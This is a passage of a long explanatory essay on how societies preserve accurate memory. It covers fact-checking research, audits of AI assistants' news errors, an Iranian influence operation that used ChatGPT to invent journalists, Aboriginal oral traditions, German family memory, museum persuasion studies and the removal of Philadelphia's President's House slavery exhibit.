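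Porter and Wood found that fact-checks reduced false beliefs in every country they studied, and that the effects varied surprisingly little between countries. They could still detect most of the effects more than two weeks later. Researchers had once worried about a "backfire effect", in which a correction makes people cling more firmly to a false belief. Wood, quoted by IET, a British engineering institution, said this had been the consensus about five years earlier but that the team found no sign of it.

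George Washington University's *New International Study Shows Fact Checks Significantly Reduce Belief in Misinformation* discloses that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact initiated the study. Full Fact had an obvious interest in finding that fact checks work, but the polling companies Ipsos MORI and YouGov collected the data.

Two weeks is short compared with how long shared memories last. The Soviet government repeated its account of Katyn for nearly fifty years, and nobody has tested whether one fact-check would withstand repetition on that scale. The experiments also guaranteed that participants saw the correction, which a newspaper cannot do.

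Crowds can help corrections reach more people. On the social network X, users write notes that appear beneath a misleading post once enough people who usually disagree have rated them helpful. *Fact-checking works* (2024), a review by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, reports that fact-checkers' articles were the third most cited source in these notes. Notes that linked to Maldita's own work seemed more credible to users and were more likely to win agreement. This may be partly because clear-cut claims are easier to check and to agree on. Even so, the volunteers who write notes evidently rely on professionals for some of the research.

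LLMs can write corrections faster than either group, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that these corrections can work well. But if newsrooms had fewer reporters, volunteers and LLMs would both have fewer facts to cite.

### When an assistant summarises the news

An AI assistant summarising the news might use the morning version of a story that the newspaper corrected at noon, drop the word "alleged", or credit a claim to an outlet that never made it. The newspaper's own article remains accurate, but the reader may never open it.

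The largest test of how often this happens is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and judged more than 3,000 answers.

The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of AI assistants' answers about the news. Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant problems in 31 percent of answers. Some answers gave no source, and others attributed a false claim to a broadcaster. The Sofia Globe's *Study* reports that 20 percent of answers had major errors of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. An answer could have both kinds of problem.

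Gemini raised the average a good deal, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three still averaged about 35 percent.

The headline figure also depends on what counts as significant. ASIS International notes that when the journalists included minor faults, 81 percent of answers had some problem. The journalists worked for broadcasters that compete with AI assistants for an audience, and they may have been strict about things readers care less about, such as attribution. But they also knew their own reporting well, so they could more easily notice when an assistant had distorted it.

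Assistants were already improving. In an earlier BBC study, from February 2025, 51 percent of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems. The comparable figure in the later study was 37 percent, presumably for the BBC's part alone, since the overall rate was 45 percent. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable than those the journalists tested, so these rates should not be taken as current. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis.

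False attribution is especially harmful to a news outlet's role as an anchor for shared beliefs. Suppose an assistant tells a reader that the BBC reported 400 deaths in a flood, when the BBC had reported 40. If she later learns the true number, she may blame the BBC, even though it got the story right, and give less weight to its next report. The BBC might never find out why she trusts it less.

About 7 percent of people who followed the news online in 2025 used AI assistants for it, according to a Reuters Institute survey reported by The Sofia Globe. Many more see AI summaries at the top of search results without choosing to use an assistant.

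### The cost of lost visits

Even an accurate summary can harm the newspaper it came from. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* explains that online news providers depend on advertising, which earns money only when people visit the page. If an assistant gives readers the information directly, the newspaper still pays for the reporting but loses the advertising income.

Wikipedia lost roughly 8 percent of its visits in a year. News sites may not have lost the same share, because people who follow an election may want the whole story rather than the single fact that someone looking up a date needs. A local newspaper with twelve reporters, funded entirely by advertising, might have to dismiss one of them if its visits and income both fell by 8 percent.

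The loyalty that Campante and colleagues found would do little to help such a newspaper. Their result was about paying subscribers who already read a lot, whereas an advertising-funded site relies more on casual visitors, the people an assistant is most likely to satisfy with a summary.

The loss would also affect what later generations can check. Many outlets may cover a parliamentary vote, but often only one reporter attends a county water board's meeting. If her job disappears, assistants will have nothing reliable to summarise about the meeting, and the subject may become a data void. Some of the local reporting that remains may not survive either, because publishers trying to protect their income have blocked archive crawlers.

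### Seven journalists who did not exist

An Iranian information operation exploited readers' trust in newspapers by inventing seven freelance journalists and persuading real publications to print their work. OpenAI called the operation "Bogus Bylines" and described it on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. InternetUA counts at least 20 outlets. Most of the articles were about the war between the United States and Iran. The operators prompted ChatGPT in Persian and hid their location. OpenAI thought they were probably a commercial firm working for a client, but could not identify either.

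Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, describes how the operators worked. They gave ChatGPT a draft in English and asked it to compare it with an outlet's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested changes, the operators approved them, and ChatGPT then wrote a covering email to the editor. The invented writers also had biographies and social media profiles. An editor who searched for a name could find earlier articles and several accounts that seemed to confirm one another.

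One of the seven, "Ervin B. Hoskins", had a column published in the Port St. Joe Star, a small Florida weekly, in September 2026. The publisher, David Adlerstein, received it from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied his newspaper with articles for years. He thought the column was thoughtful and didn't check who had written it. Readers trusted the newspaper, and the newspaper trusted PeaceVoice, which had not known that Hoskins was invented.

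Larger outlets were also deceived. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites an NBC News count of at least 21 articles published under four of the invented authors' names in the London-based Middle East Monitor. Hoskins also posted on the American site Daily Kos, but in a section where anyone can publish without an editor's approval.

It is unclear whether the articles changed anyone's mind. One outlet had nearly two million followers on Facebook, though most followers of a page never see any given post. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which got few likes or replies. OpenAI concluded that campaigns placing stories in established media reached more people than those using fake accounts. Operators would therefore have good reason to put more effort into deceiving editors.

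#### What editors could have checked

Fact-checking the columns might not have helped. Mina points out that an article could legitimately criticise American policy while hiding who had commissioned the piece. The editors needed to check the author's provenance, much as historians at Kew needed to know how a paper had got into a file.

Several simple checks were available. Location information on Hoskins's social media accounts pointed to Iran, although his biography called him an American. InternetUA reports that OpenAI's public image checker identified his portrait as made with OpenAI's own software, though it might have missed a portrait made with another company's program. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) adds that the name of another invented author, "Michael Harrison", had come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. An editor who received a Harrison article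 after that might have found the warning.

A video call with a few questions about the writer's home town would probably have exposed most of the seven. Real-time AI video may soon make this less reliable, so editors could also ask for a reference from someone they already know. Opinion columns are often unpaid, so nobody asks the author for a bank account or a tax form. These checks take time, and a weekly with one or two staff may reasonably expect its supplier to do them. PeaceVoice could check each author once on behalf of every newspaper it serves.

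PeaceVoice has instead tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. The new rules would have caught the Hoskins column only if someone had recognised that AI was involved. They might also exclude an honest writer who used a chatbot to correct her English, and they would not stop someone from submitting columns by a paid human writer under an invented author's name.

OpenAI discovered the operation because the operators used its product. If they had run a freely available model on their own computers, no company could have read their instructions, and the editors' checks would have been the main defence. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian campaign would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. Editors have now largely lost the warning that awkward language used to give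 them.

Some deceptions would pass a careful fact-check. OpenAI's investigation also covered Russian operatives who said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. A Polish report on it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. A journalist who checked whether the event had happened would have correctly confirmed that it had. To uncover the deception, she would have had to ask the school who had requested the event, and then call the education authority.

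After the exposure, Middle East Monitor removed the invented authors' pages, while the Hoskins posts on Daily Kos were still online when NPR reported the story. Neither response helps a later reader much. The National Archives kept its forgeries and labelled them, and a newspaper could do the same by leaving each column online with a notice that its author did not exist. Someone who found a copy on another site could then trace it back to the original and learn who really sent it.

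## Oral tradition: Aboriginal accounts of rising seas and German family memories

Unlike a newspaper, which can label a false column because it still has the text, people who retell a story aloud leave no earlier version for listeners to compare with the new one. Many scholars therefore think that an oral account of a particular event lasts 500 to 800 years at most before embellishment hides the original. Patrick Nunn, a geographer, and Nicholas Reid, a linguist, argue in *Aboriginal Memories of Inundation of the Australian Coast* (2015) that Aboriginal Australians have preserved accounts for about ten times as long. They collected stories from 21 places around the coast and believe that most describe the sea rising after the last ice age, more than 7,000 years ago.

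### From a story to a date

Kangaroo Island lies off South Australia, 13.5 kilometres from the mainland across a strait called Backstairs Passage. The Raminyerar and Jaralde peoples of the mainland tell of an ancestor, Ngurunduri, whose two wives ran away from him. He saw them crossing to the island on foot and angrily made the sea rise. The women drowned and became the small islands now called The Pages, and the water never went down. Most versions include a line of boulders that people could walk or wade between, and in a few they had to swim in places.

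The passage is now more than 30 metres deep. Nunn and Reid estimated that people without boats could probably have crossed when the sea was 32 or 33 metres lower than today, and that at 35 metres lower they may have had dry land all the way. According to a published reconstruction of Australian sea levels, the sea last stood that low between about 10,080 and 10,950 years ago.

The same method gave dates from 7,250 to more than 13,000 years ago for 19 of the 21 places. The stories from the other two may describe recent changes to sandbanks and beaches. Some of the 19 dates are also doubtful. Port Phillip Bay, beside Melbourne, seems to have dried out between 2,800 and 1,000 years ago after sediment blocked its entrance, and the local stories of hunting kangaroos there may date from then.

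A few details in the Aboriginal accounts would be hard to guess from the shore. The Indindji people of Queensland have a name for a place now under water between Fitzroy Island and the mainland. They call it Mudaga, after the pencil pines that once grew there. In the north, people on the Goulburn Islands know of two lost islands. Researchers have matched these to a shoal 9 to 11 metres down, though anyone who fished there might have known about it.

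### Relatives who check the story

Ten thousand years is about 400 generations, so even rare mistakes would add up. Nunn and Reid think a custom of checking the stories may have prevented this. A man teaches his children the stories of his country, and his sister's children are responsible for judging whether his son knows them properly. Speakers of Aboriginal English call this the "owner-manager" relationship. Land usually passes through the father's line, so a sister's children tend to belong to a different landowning group and have less reason to flatter the teller.

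Some invented numbers show how much checkers could matter. Suppose each generation retells a story once, and a teller gets the main point wrong one time in ten. After 22 generations, or about 550 years, the chance that nobody has got it wrong is below 10 percent. A relative who catches nine in ten mistakes cuts the error rate to 1 in 100, but the main point still has only a 2 percent chance of surviving 400 generations. A second relative who catches nine in ten of the remaining mistakes cuts the error rate to 1 in 1,000 and raises that chance to 67 percent.

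This works only if the two relatives make their mistakes independently. If the same grandfather taught them both, they may have learned the same mistake from him, much as seven libraries can share a flaw in their software.

People also needed a reason to keep telling the stories after the sea stopped rising. Nunn and Reid suggest that knowing the name of a drowned place helped a family show that it belonged to that country. But they caution against assuming that present customs existed thousands of years ago. The checking explains how a story could have lasted that long, but it isn't evidence that one did.

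### Objections to the dates

Nunn and Reid work out when the landscape last matched each story, but someone could have made up the story much later. Their method would also have given a date to almost any story of lost land in these places, because they were all dry land 20,000 years ago. The stories can often be read in more than one way as well. The Spencer Gulf story could describe flooding when the sea was anywhere from 22 to 50 metres lower, depending on which part of the gulf it refers to.

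People may also have invented stories to explain what they saw. Anyone who looks at an island a short way offshore can imagine that it was once joined to the mainland. Nunn and Reid acknowledge that some Aboriginal accounts link meteors to craters that formed long before humans reached Australia. They argue that a coastline offers fewer clues of this kind, and that the stories all describe the sea rising, never falling. But people trying to explain why islands are cut off would also have said that the sea rose, so this pattern is consistent with both memory and invention.

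A useful test would compare islands that were once joined to the mainland with islands that never were. If people told stories of a lost crossing only about the first group, invention would be a poor explanation. The paper's closest example is Melville Island in the north. Its people, the Tiwi, tell of an ancestor whose route fits the shallow southern crossing, while Nunn and Reid know of no story about the deeper channel to the east. But this is a single case, and the small islands along the southern route make a crossing there easier to imagine.

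The historian David Henige had criticised earlier claims of this kind in *Impossible to Disprove Yet Impossible to Believe* (2009), pointing out that missionaries in Australia usually began their translations with Genesis, which includes Noah's flood. This is a concern with the Kangaroo Island story, because two of the people who first wrote it down, H. E. A. Meyer and George Taplin, were missionaries. Nunn and Reid observe that flood stories elsewhere, including the biblical one, end with the water going down, but in the Australian stories the sea stays. This makes simple borrowing unlikely, though a storyteller could have adapted Noah's flood to explain a local strait.

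Henige also cites a simulation suggesting that half of all small family lines die out within three generations. A story that belonged to one family might have been lost when the family died out, unless the relatives who checked the story passed it on.

People who think oral traditions can last for thousands of years often cite a story told by the Klamath people of Oregon, in which a spirit pulls a mountain down on a demon. The story seems to describe the eruption that formed Crater Lake 7,700 years ago. Language Log's *The tyranny of literacy* argues that literate people wrongly judge it impossible to remember events for that long. The Klamath story is harder to explain as a guess than a story about an island, because a lake doesn't obviously suggest a missing mountain. But it too is about a landmark that every generation could see and wonder about.

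Nunn and Reid concede that nobody can prove the age of the Australian stories. The geology shows that the stories could be as old as claimed, and the names of drowned places make it plausible that they preserve some real memory. But a memory institution wouldn't need to last anywhere near 10,000 years to be useful against AI persuasion. An oral account that stayed accurate for 200 years would outlast most web pages.

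### Grandpa wasn't a Nazi

In some German families, the meaning of a story was reversed within three generations. For *Opa war kein Nazi* ("Grandpa Wasn't a Nazi"), Welzer, Moller and Tschuggnall (2002) studied how 40 families talked about the Nazi period. They conducted 142 separate interviews with grandparents, children and grandchildren, and also recorded each family talking together after watching ten minutes of amateur film from the 1930s and 1940s. The researchers compared their method to the children's game in which players whisper a message from one to the next.

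The interviews contained 2,535 stories, and many changed from one generation to the next. In the retelling, antisemites became members of the resistance, Gestapo officers became protectors of Jews, and people who had refused to help refugees after the war were said to have hidden Jews during it. The researchers call this "cumulative heroisation". The grandparents had often made no such claims, but their grandchildren seized on any hint of a good deed.

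Two men told their families about murders they had committed. When researchers later interviewed the children and grandchildren alone, none of them mentioned the killings. Although the families had heard about the murders from the killers themselves, the murders did not become part of the family story.

Welzer and colleagues argue that these young people's knowledge of the Holocaust made the problem worse, because the more terrible the regime seemed, the more they needed their own relatives to have had no part in it. They describe the grandchildren as having both an "encyclopedia" of facts learned at school and an "album" of family stories and photographs. A school or museum could therefore teach the facts successfully without changing what pupils believe about their grandfathers.

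The sample was not representative. The researchers found families through personal contacts, approached about 150, interviewed 43 and had to leave out three of those. All of the families interviewed were willing to discuss the period, and families that refuse might remember it better or worse. But the comparison between generations doesn't depend on a representative sample, because the researchers had recordings of what the grandparents said.

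Written evidence could still correct a family's story. After one great-grandfather died, his relatives found a chronicle he had written, and it changed how they all thought of him, though the grandchildren found this hardest to accept. In Dresden, by contrast, many people remembered low-flying aircraft shooting at fleeing civilians during the 1945 bombing, and the historian Helmut Schnatz used flight plans and logbooks to show that there was no evidence for this. When he presented his findings, elderly residents in the audience were outraged and trusted their own memories over the intact logbooks.

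Later polls by researchers at Bielefeld University, summarised in the EVZ Foundation's *MEMO Study*, are consistent with the interviews. In 2018, 69 percent of respondents denied that any of their ancestors had been among the perpetrators of the Second World War. In 2020, 65 percent thought that they would have helped potential victims, although respondents estimated that only 15 percent of Germans had done so.

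The EVZ Foundation's *MEMO Gedenkanstoß [Call to remember]* (2025) found that 19.3 percent of people agreed that many German families still owe their prosperity to Nazi-era crimes. Only 2.8 percent agreed that their own family does. Both answers could be accurate, since "many families" might still be a small share of the total, and some respondents' ancestors lived elsewhere. Unlike the interviews, the surveys can't show stories changing, but they suggest that Germans commonly accept the general history while exempting their own relatives from it.

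### Why some stories change faster than others

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied such changes at Cambridge in the early twentieth century. In his "serial reproduction" experiments, one person read a short story or looked at a drawing and reproduced it from memory a little later. Each later person saw only the previous person's version and reproduced that. His best-known text was a Native American tale, "The War of the Ghosts". As people passed it on, it became shorter and lost names and odd details. It also came to resemble the kind of story an English reader would expect, with canoes, for example, becoming boats.

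Bartlett's participants had no time to rehearse, no listeners who already knew the story and no consequences for getting it wrong. His experiments therefore show what happens to a story without these safeguards, but provide little evidence about stories that a community works to preserve.

Jan Vansina, the anthropologist who described the "floating gap", worked out how historians could tell these situations apart. They should ask whether the words are fixed, as in a poem or ritual formula, or whether the teller may choose them. They should also ask who may perform the account, whether the audience can object, and who gains from a particular version. Then they should collect several versions, check whether they are independent, and compare them with evidence from outside the tradition.

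By these standards, the Kangaroo Island story is stronger than a family anecdote but weaker than the Rigveda, which priests learned word for word. Its plot is stable, but the crossing is a strip of land in some versions and a line of boulders or partly a swim in others. The peoples who told it were neighbours, so their versions may have a single origin. But Aboriginal groups also passed on such knowledge in songs, dances and ceremonies, where many people could notice a change.

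The German families had almost none of these protections. Nobody was responsible for checking the stories, and the conversations were private, among people who loved the speaker. According to Welzer and colleagues, relatives almost never asked questions such as "What did you do there?" Vague stories passed most easily between generations because listeners could fill the gaps with whatever made sense to them, which is much harder to do with a fixed text.

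How accurately families remember an event depends on their motives as well as on how they pass the story down. Polish families kept an accurate account of who was responsible for Katyn through equally private conversations, but the victims were their own relatives and the truth did not shame them.

The two main cases are also unequal as evidence. The German researchers recorded the first version and could measure how far later ones departed from it. Nobody has a recording of the first Aboriginal version, so researchers can only infer the accuracy of later accounts from geology. It is reasonable to think that checkers and public performance protect a story, but this comparison can't show by how much.

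### When talk gives way to records

Most accounts have no appointed keepers and survive only if someone writes them down. Candia, Jara-Figueroa and colleagues (2019), in *The universal decay of collective memory and attention*, tried to measure this change using citations of academic papers and patents, and the online attention that songs, films and biographies received. They found that attention after t years follows the formula

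C₁·e^(−αt) + C₂·e^(−βt)

The first part shrinks quickly and the second slowly. Candia and colleagues explain this with a model in which people first sustain attention to a subject by talking about it. Some of that attention disappears, and some passes into records, where it fades more slowly.

Suppose attention starts at 100. Each year people forget what they talk about at a rate of 0.20, and it passes into records at a rate of 0.05, so talk declines at a combined rate of 0.25. Attention to the records fades at 0.01. The slow part then starts at 100 × 0.05 / (0.25 − 0.01), or about 21, which leaves 79 for the fast part:

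79·e^(−0.25t) + 21·e^(−0.01t)

Attention falls to 25 after ten years and about 13 after fifty. If nothing had passed into records, it would be 14 after ten years and almost zero after fifty.

When Candia and colleagues fitted the model to data, biographies stayed in the talking phase longest, for 20 to 30 years, and music shortest, for about 5.6 years. These figures depend heavily on what researchers count. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) followed mentions of 2,362 people after their deaths, using a similar two-part model with a different curve. The part it attributed to everyday communication fell below the steady part after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter. Both studies inferred conversations from the shape of a curve, without observing them directly.

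The model also measures attention, not accuracy. The German grandchildren had plenty to say about their grandfathers, but much of it was wrong. The model also can't explain a tradition that lasts for millennia, because even the slowly decaying part of the example would fall to a thousandth of a point after 1,000 years. For a story to last that long, people would have to renew attention to it by teaching it to each generation, as the Aboriginal system of checking requires.

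### AI pictures and AI versions

Some oral historians have begun to use AI to help people describe places that no longer exist. In *Visual Reconstruction as Memory Negotiation*, Zhang (2026) proposes a method for communities with few old photographs. An interviewer asks an elder to describe a scene, such as a demolished building, and an image generator turns the description into a draft picture. The elder points out mistakes and the interviewer revises the picture. If several elders remember the place, they compare their pictures and discuss the differences. The archive keeps every draft and notes on where the elders agreed and disagreed.

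Zhang wants the picture to prompt discussion, not to prove what the building looked like, but warns that people may treat it as evidence. An elder who sees a plausible window in the first draft may start to remember one. The method still needs a proper evaluation, but other research suggests that images can distort memory. In an experiment by Pataranutaporn's team, AI videos made from edited images doubled the number of false memories, and some Germans in Welzer's study recounted scenes from war films as their own experience.

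Keeping the drafts would let a later historian see when a detail first appeared. Recording each elder's full spoken account before anyone sees a picture, and then making a separate first picture with each elder, would be safer still. If all the elders start from the same draft, their agreement may come from the image generator.

AI-written versions of a tradition could cause a similar problem on a larger scale. In his earlier essay *Truths yet Unborn?*, Henige describes oral traditions as continuously adopting material from other cultures. His later article cites New Zealand, where Maori claimants in land cases found it hard to present their own traditions without referring to 170 years of written sources. A chatbot that retold the Ngurunduri story with an invented ending could add to this mixture. The relatives responsible for the story would have the authority to reject that ending, but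 they could use it only if the young person who read it asked them.

The chatbot experiments by Hackenburg, Costello and others are a poor guide to how a community would respond, because their participants talked to the AI alone. Researchers could test this more closely by showing people an AI version of a local story with one detail changed, letting half of them discuss it with the story's keepers, and asking everyone to retell it months later. They would need the community's consent, and even then they might permanently add the false detail to the story.

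The community could compare later versions of a story with a dated recording. Meyer published his account of Ngurunduri in 1846, for example, so chatbots can't have influenced it. Putting more recordings online would also help chatbots answer correctly, but it could break the community's rules about who may tell a story and who may hear it. An archive could instead keep a recording closed, publish only its hash, and let the story's keepers decide who may listen.

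## Museums and memorials: whether they change minds and who controls them

Young people in Welzer's study knew the history of the Nazi period and still exempted their own grandparents from it. The founders of museums about political violence usually want visitors to learn the facts, but also to feel for the victims and reject whatever made the violence possible. Researchers have tested whether this works, with mixed results.

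### An hour in Santiago

General Augusto Pinochet's military government ruled Chile from 1973 to 1990, and its forces tortured and murdered opponents. Chileans still disagree about his rule, and in a 2015 poll one in five viewed him positively. The state-funded Museum of Memory and Human Rights, which opened in Santiago in 2010, sides clearly with the victims. Visitors hear the last radio speech of Salvador Allende, the elected president the army overthrew, and watch survivors describe torture on video. The top floor covers the resistance and the referendum that ended the regime.

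For *Do transitional justice museums persuade visitors?* (2020), Balcells, Palanza and Voytas ran a field experiment at the museum. They surveyed students at Chile's Catholic University, excluded anyone who had already visited the museum, and randomly assigned 502 volunteers to two equal groups. Only 269 turned up for the experiment in March 2017. Volunteers did not know their group until they arrived, so the absences probably did not bias the comparison much. One group took a bus to the museum, spent an hour there with an audio guide and answered a survey. The other answered the same questions in a computer lab.

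| Question | Scale | Average without a visit | Effect of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with democracy | 0–3 | 1.16 | +0.14 |
| Satisfaction with the government | 0–3 | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| Trust in the church | 0–3 | 1.15 | +0.18 |
| Support for compensating victims | 0–3 | 1.93 | +0.19 |
| Support for pardoning perpetrators | 0–3 | 0.56 | +0.22 |
| Agreement that dwelling on the past holds Chile back | 0–4 | 1.94 | −0.32 |

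These effects are 5 to 8 percent of each scale's range. The chatbots in Hackenburg's study moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale in about nine minutes. The questions were too different for a close comparison, but a museum visit does not seem to change opinions more than a conversation with an AI, and it takes much longer to arrange.

Support for a military government also fell, by 11 percent. Trust in the police and the army seemed to fall too, but those changes were too small to be reliable. Trust in the church rose. The museum devotes a lot of space to the help that Catholic groups gave victims, so visitors apparently responded to what the curators had chosen to emphasise.

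Students on the right were more likely to think the museum had a left-wing bias, and one called it "100% politically charged". Even so, the visit moved students on the left and right in the same direction on most questions. Support for a military government fell by 17 percent among students on the right, and the gap between left and right in satisfaction with democracy shrank from 0.26 to 0.12. The estimates for each side are uncertain because the groups were small, but they suggest that a museum can influence people who say they don't trust it.

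Only 13 percent of visitors said the information was new to them. Visitors left more fearful, disgusted, guilty and inspired than the students in the computer lab. Balcells and colleagues think these emotions explain much of the museum's persuasive effect, though their experiment could not separate the effect of emotion from that of information. In the chatbot experiments, by contrast, the models were much less persuasive when they could not use facts.

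Visitors may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But their support for pardons increased, and students trying to please the researchers would more likely have demanded punishment after an hour of testimony about torture.

It is unclear how long the effects lasted. The researchers repeated the survey after one week, eight weeks and six months, and only 131 people answered the last one. Most of the differences were still in the same direction, but they were generally no longer statistically significant after the first week. Balcells and colleagues conclude that some effects lasted six months, but the final sample was too small to establish this.

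### Memorial stones and votes in Berlin

People voting in a secret ballot aren't trying to please a researcher. Oguzhan Turkoglu, Ruth Ditlmann and Berenike Firestone (2023) used election results to study *Stolpersteine*, or "stumbling stones". Each of these small brass paving stones gives the name and fate of a victim of the Nazis and lies outside the last home that person chose freely.

Williamson's *How commemorating victims of past atrocities can reduce support* describes a study that matched the date and place of each new stone in Berlin with polling station results from seven elections between 2013 and 2021. The researchers looked at the vote for Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that has played down Nazi crimes. After one or more stones appeared in an area, the AfD's share of the vote there was 0.96 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. The party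 averaged around 10 percent. Turnout did not change, and many of the lost votes went to the centre-right Christian Democrats.

Neighbourhoods that dislike the AfD may also be the ones that ask for stones, so the researchers compared how the party's vote share changed within each area. Suppose the AfD rises from 8 to 10 percent in an area that gets a stone and from 11 to 14 percent in one that doesn't. Comparing 10 with 14 would exaggerate the effect, because the first area already supported the party less. Comparing the increases, 2 points and 3 points, gives an effect of −1 point.

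This method controls for permanent differences between areas and for swings that affect the whole city. An area could still have been changing already, for instance because left-leaning tenants were moving in and ordering stones, but about 80 percent of the people who commission stones live outside Berlin. The process is also slow, so whether a stone arrives just before or just after an election is largely a matter of chance. The researchers compared areas that received stones a few months before an election with areas that received them a few months after. Someone had requested a stone in both, but only voters in the first group could have seen it before they voted. The AfD did worse in the first group, which is good evidence that the stones themselves reduced its vote.

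The election results cannot show why votes shifted. In a small survey of Berlin residents, the stones were associated with empathy and awareness of past atrocities. People may also take a stone as a sign that their neighbours value respectful remembrance. Someone who switched from the AfD to the Christian Democrats may not have changed any belief about the Holocaust, and may never have doubted that it happened.

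### Strong feelings and unchanged views

Ruipérez Núñez and Sauter (2025) found that memorials can upset people without changing their opinions. For *Can Monuments to Victims Increase Tolerance?*, they showed a photograph of *Stolpersteine* to some of the 738 Germans in an online survey. Those who saw it felt much less joy and more anger, sadness and disgust, but their attitudes to refugees, minorities and democracy mostly stayed the same. People on the right seemed to become more hostile to refugees, though the effect was reliable on only one question.

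This contradicts the Berlin result less directly than it might seem to. One photograph on a screen is a weaker reminder than a stone someone walks past every day. Most participants were also already very tolerant, with average scores above 9 out of 10 for the minorities in the survey, so they had little room to become more tolerant.

Balcells and Voytas later studied an exhibition in Belfast about the Troubles, the decades of violence in Northern Ireland. Their study, published in 2026 and described in *How a Northern Ireland Museum Evokes Emotion Without Changing Minds*, combined focus groups, an experiment with visitors and a survey experiment. Nearly 1,400 people took part. The exhibits stirred strong emotions but did not measurably change how people saw the violence or what they thought should be done about it.

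The Belfast curators avoided promoting any single interpretation, which may explain the difference from Santiago. One advantage of their approach is that the exhibition did not seem to make divisions worse. But the conflicts also differed, since most of the blame in Chile falls on one government, while in Northern Ireland several armed groups killed people and each community has its own victims to remember.

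A Romanian case suggests that a museum may not change minds even when it takes a clear position. The Sighet memorial museum, in a former prison for opponents of the communist regime, condemns that regime without reservation. *Museums and Transitional Justice* (2021) compares 43 geography students who had visited it with 18 who had not. The visit made students think about how the past differed from the present, but it had little effect on their overall view of communism. They had already formed that view, largely from what their families told them, and did not accept the museum's condemnation uncritically. Family stories were just as hard to change in the German interviews.

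The Romanian evidence is weaker than the Chilean. The students chose whether to go on the field trip that included the museum, and researchers using focus groups could easily miss an effect as small as those in Santiago. The museum also relies heavily on text and photographs, so it may have been less moving.

In Germany, frequent reminders of the Nazi past might help the far right. Hoerner, Jaax and Rodon (2019), in *The long-term impact of the location of concentration camps*, found that far-right parties won a larger share of the vote near former camps in the 2013 and 2017 federal elections. They suggest this may be due to "memory satiation", in which people constantly reminded of the past become more receptive to politicians who want to move on from it. However, the Nazis did not choose camp sites at random, and places near them may differ from other places in many ways. The study also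 measured how far people lived from a camp, which is a poor guide to how often they see a memorial. The Berlin comparison of stones laid before and after elections handles these problems much better.

Attempts to change public memory can also provoke a backlash. Williamson cites research from Spain, where a far-right party gained support after the authorities removed street names linked to the former dictatorship. He expects memorials to work best where most people already accept the facts, as in Berlin, and to be riskier where people still dispute them.

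### What nobody has tested

Most of these studies measured attitudes or votes. A student may leave a museum more satisfied with democracy without having a more accurate idea of how many people the regime killed. Beliefs about the number of victims are also the kind that a forged document or a chatbot might undermine.

None of the studies tested whether a visit helps people resist persuasion by AI. Researchers could test this by adding a second stage to the Santiago experiment, in which both groups talk with a chatbot a week after the visit. The chatbot would argue that the regime's victims had exaggerated its crimes. If the students who had visited changed their estimates of those crimes less than the others did, the visit would have helped them resist the chatbot's argument. Afterward, the researchers would have to correct the false claims, as Costello and Pelrine's team did.

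The AI-generated camp scenes that German memorials protested against in January 2026 can move people as museum exhibitions do, but they have no evidence behind them. An exhibition that relies mainly on emotion may therefore give visitors little protection against such pictures unless it also shows them how historians know what happened.

### Slavery at the President's House

If visitors respond to what curators emphasise, anyone who can overrule the curators can also influence visitors. Whoever controls a memorial's site can often decide what people see there. Munich, for example, does not allow *Stolpersteine* on public ground. Critics of the stones object that people would step on the victims. A dispute in Philadelphia shows what can happen when a national government owns both the site and the exhibits.

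George Washington lived in Philadelphia for most of his presidency and kept nine enslaved people in his house there. Later owners demolished it. In *City of Philadelphia v. Secretary U.S. Department of Interior*, Judge Thomas Hardiman (2026) recounts how researchers in the early 2000s worked out exactly where it had stood. The slave quarters had been at what was now the entrance to a new centre for the Liberty Bell. The city and the National Park Service, the federal agency that runs the surrounding park, created an exhibition that opened on the site in 2010. Visitors could read about Hercules, Washington's chef, and Oney Judge, a maid who escaped to New Hampshire in 1796.

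On 22 January 2026 the Park Service took down the panels and switched off the videos. It left in place a wall engraved with the nine people's names and the footprints in the concrete that honour Judge's escape.

#### The government's reasons

The Park Service was carrying out an order that President Trump signed in March 2025. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *City of Philadelphia v. Burgum* quotes the order's instruction that federal monuments must not "inappropriately disparage Americans past or living". The Interior Department, which oversees the Park Service, called the exhibition "divisive" and said it disparaged Washington, according to ABC News' *Philadelphia groups sue Trump administration over changes at slavery memorial* (2026). In court, the government argued that the house stood on federal land and that no law restricted the removal. It also said that the city could teach this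 history elsewhere, and that forcing the government to display the panels would violate its right to free speech, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

In his order, Trump complained in general terms of a "distorted narrative" of American history. But none of these arguments cited a false statement on the panels.

#### The city's lawsuit

Philadelphia sued on the day of the removal. On 16 February Judge Cynthia Rufe ordered the Park Service to restore the exhibition, writing that the government "cannot arbitrarily decide what is true". Staff began to put the panels back three days later, but in April an appeals court suspended the order.

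On 18 June the appeals court ruled against the city. Judge Hardiman wrote in the opinion that Philadelphia had donated the exhibition to the Park Service and given up any property rights in it. A 1948 law requires the city's agreement to some changes, but only in the five-acre square that the city owns, a block south of the house. The court also held that taking down an exhibit was not the kind of official action it could review under the law the city had relied on. It added that the removal was not final, because the Park Service had replacement panels ready.

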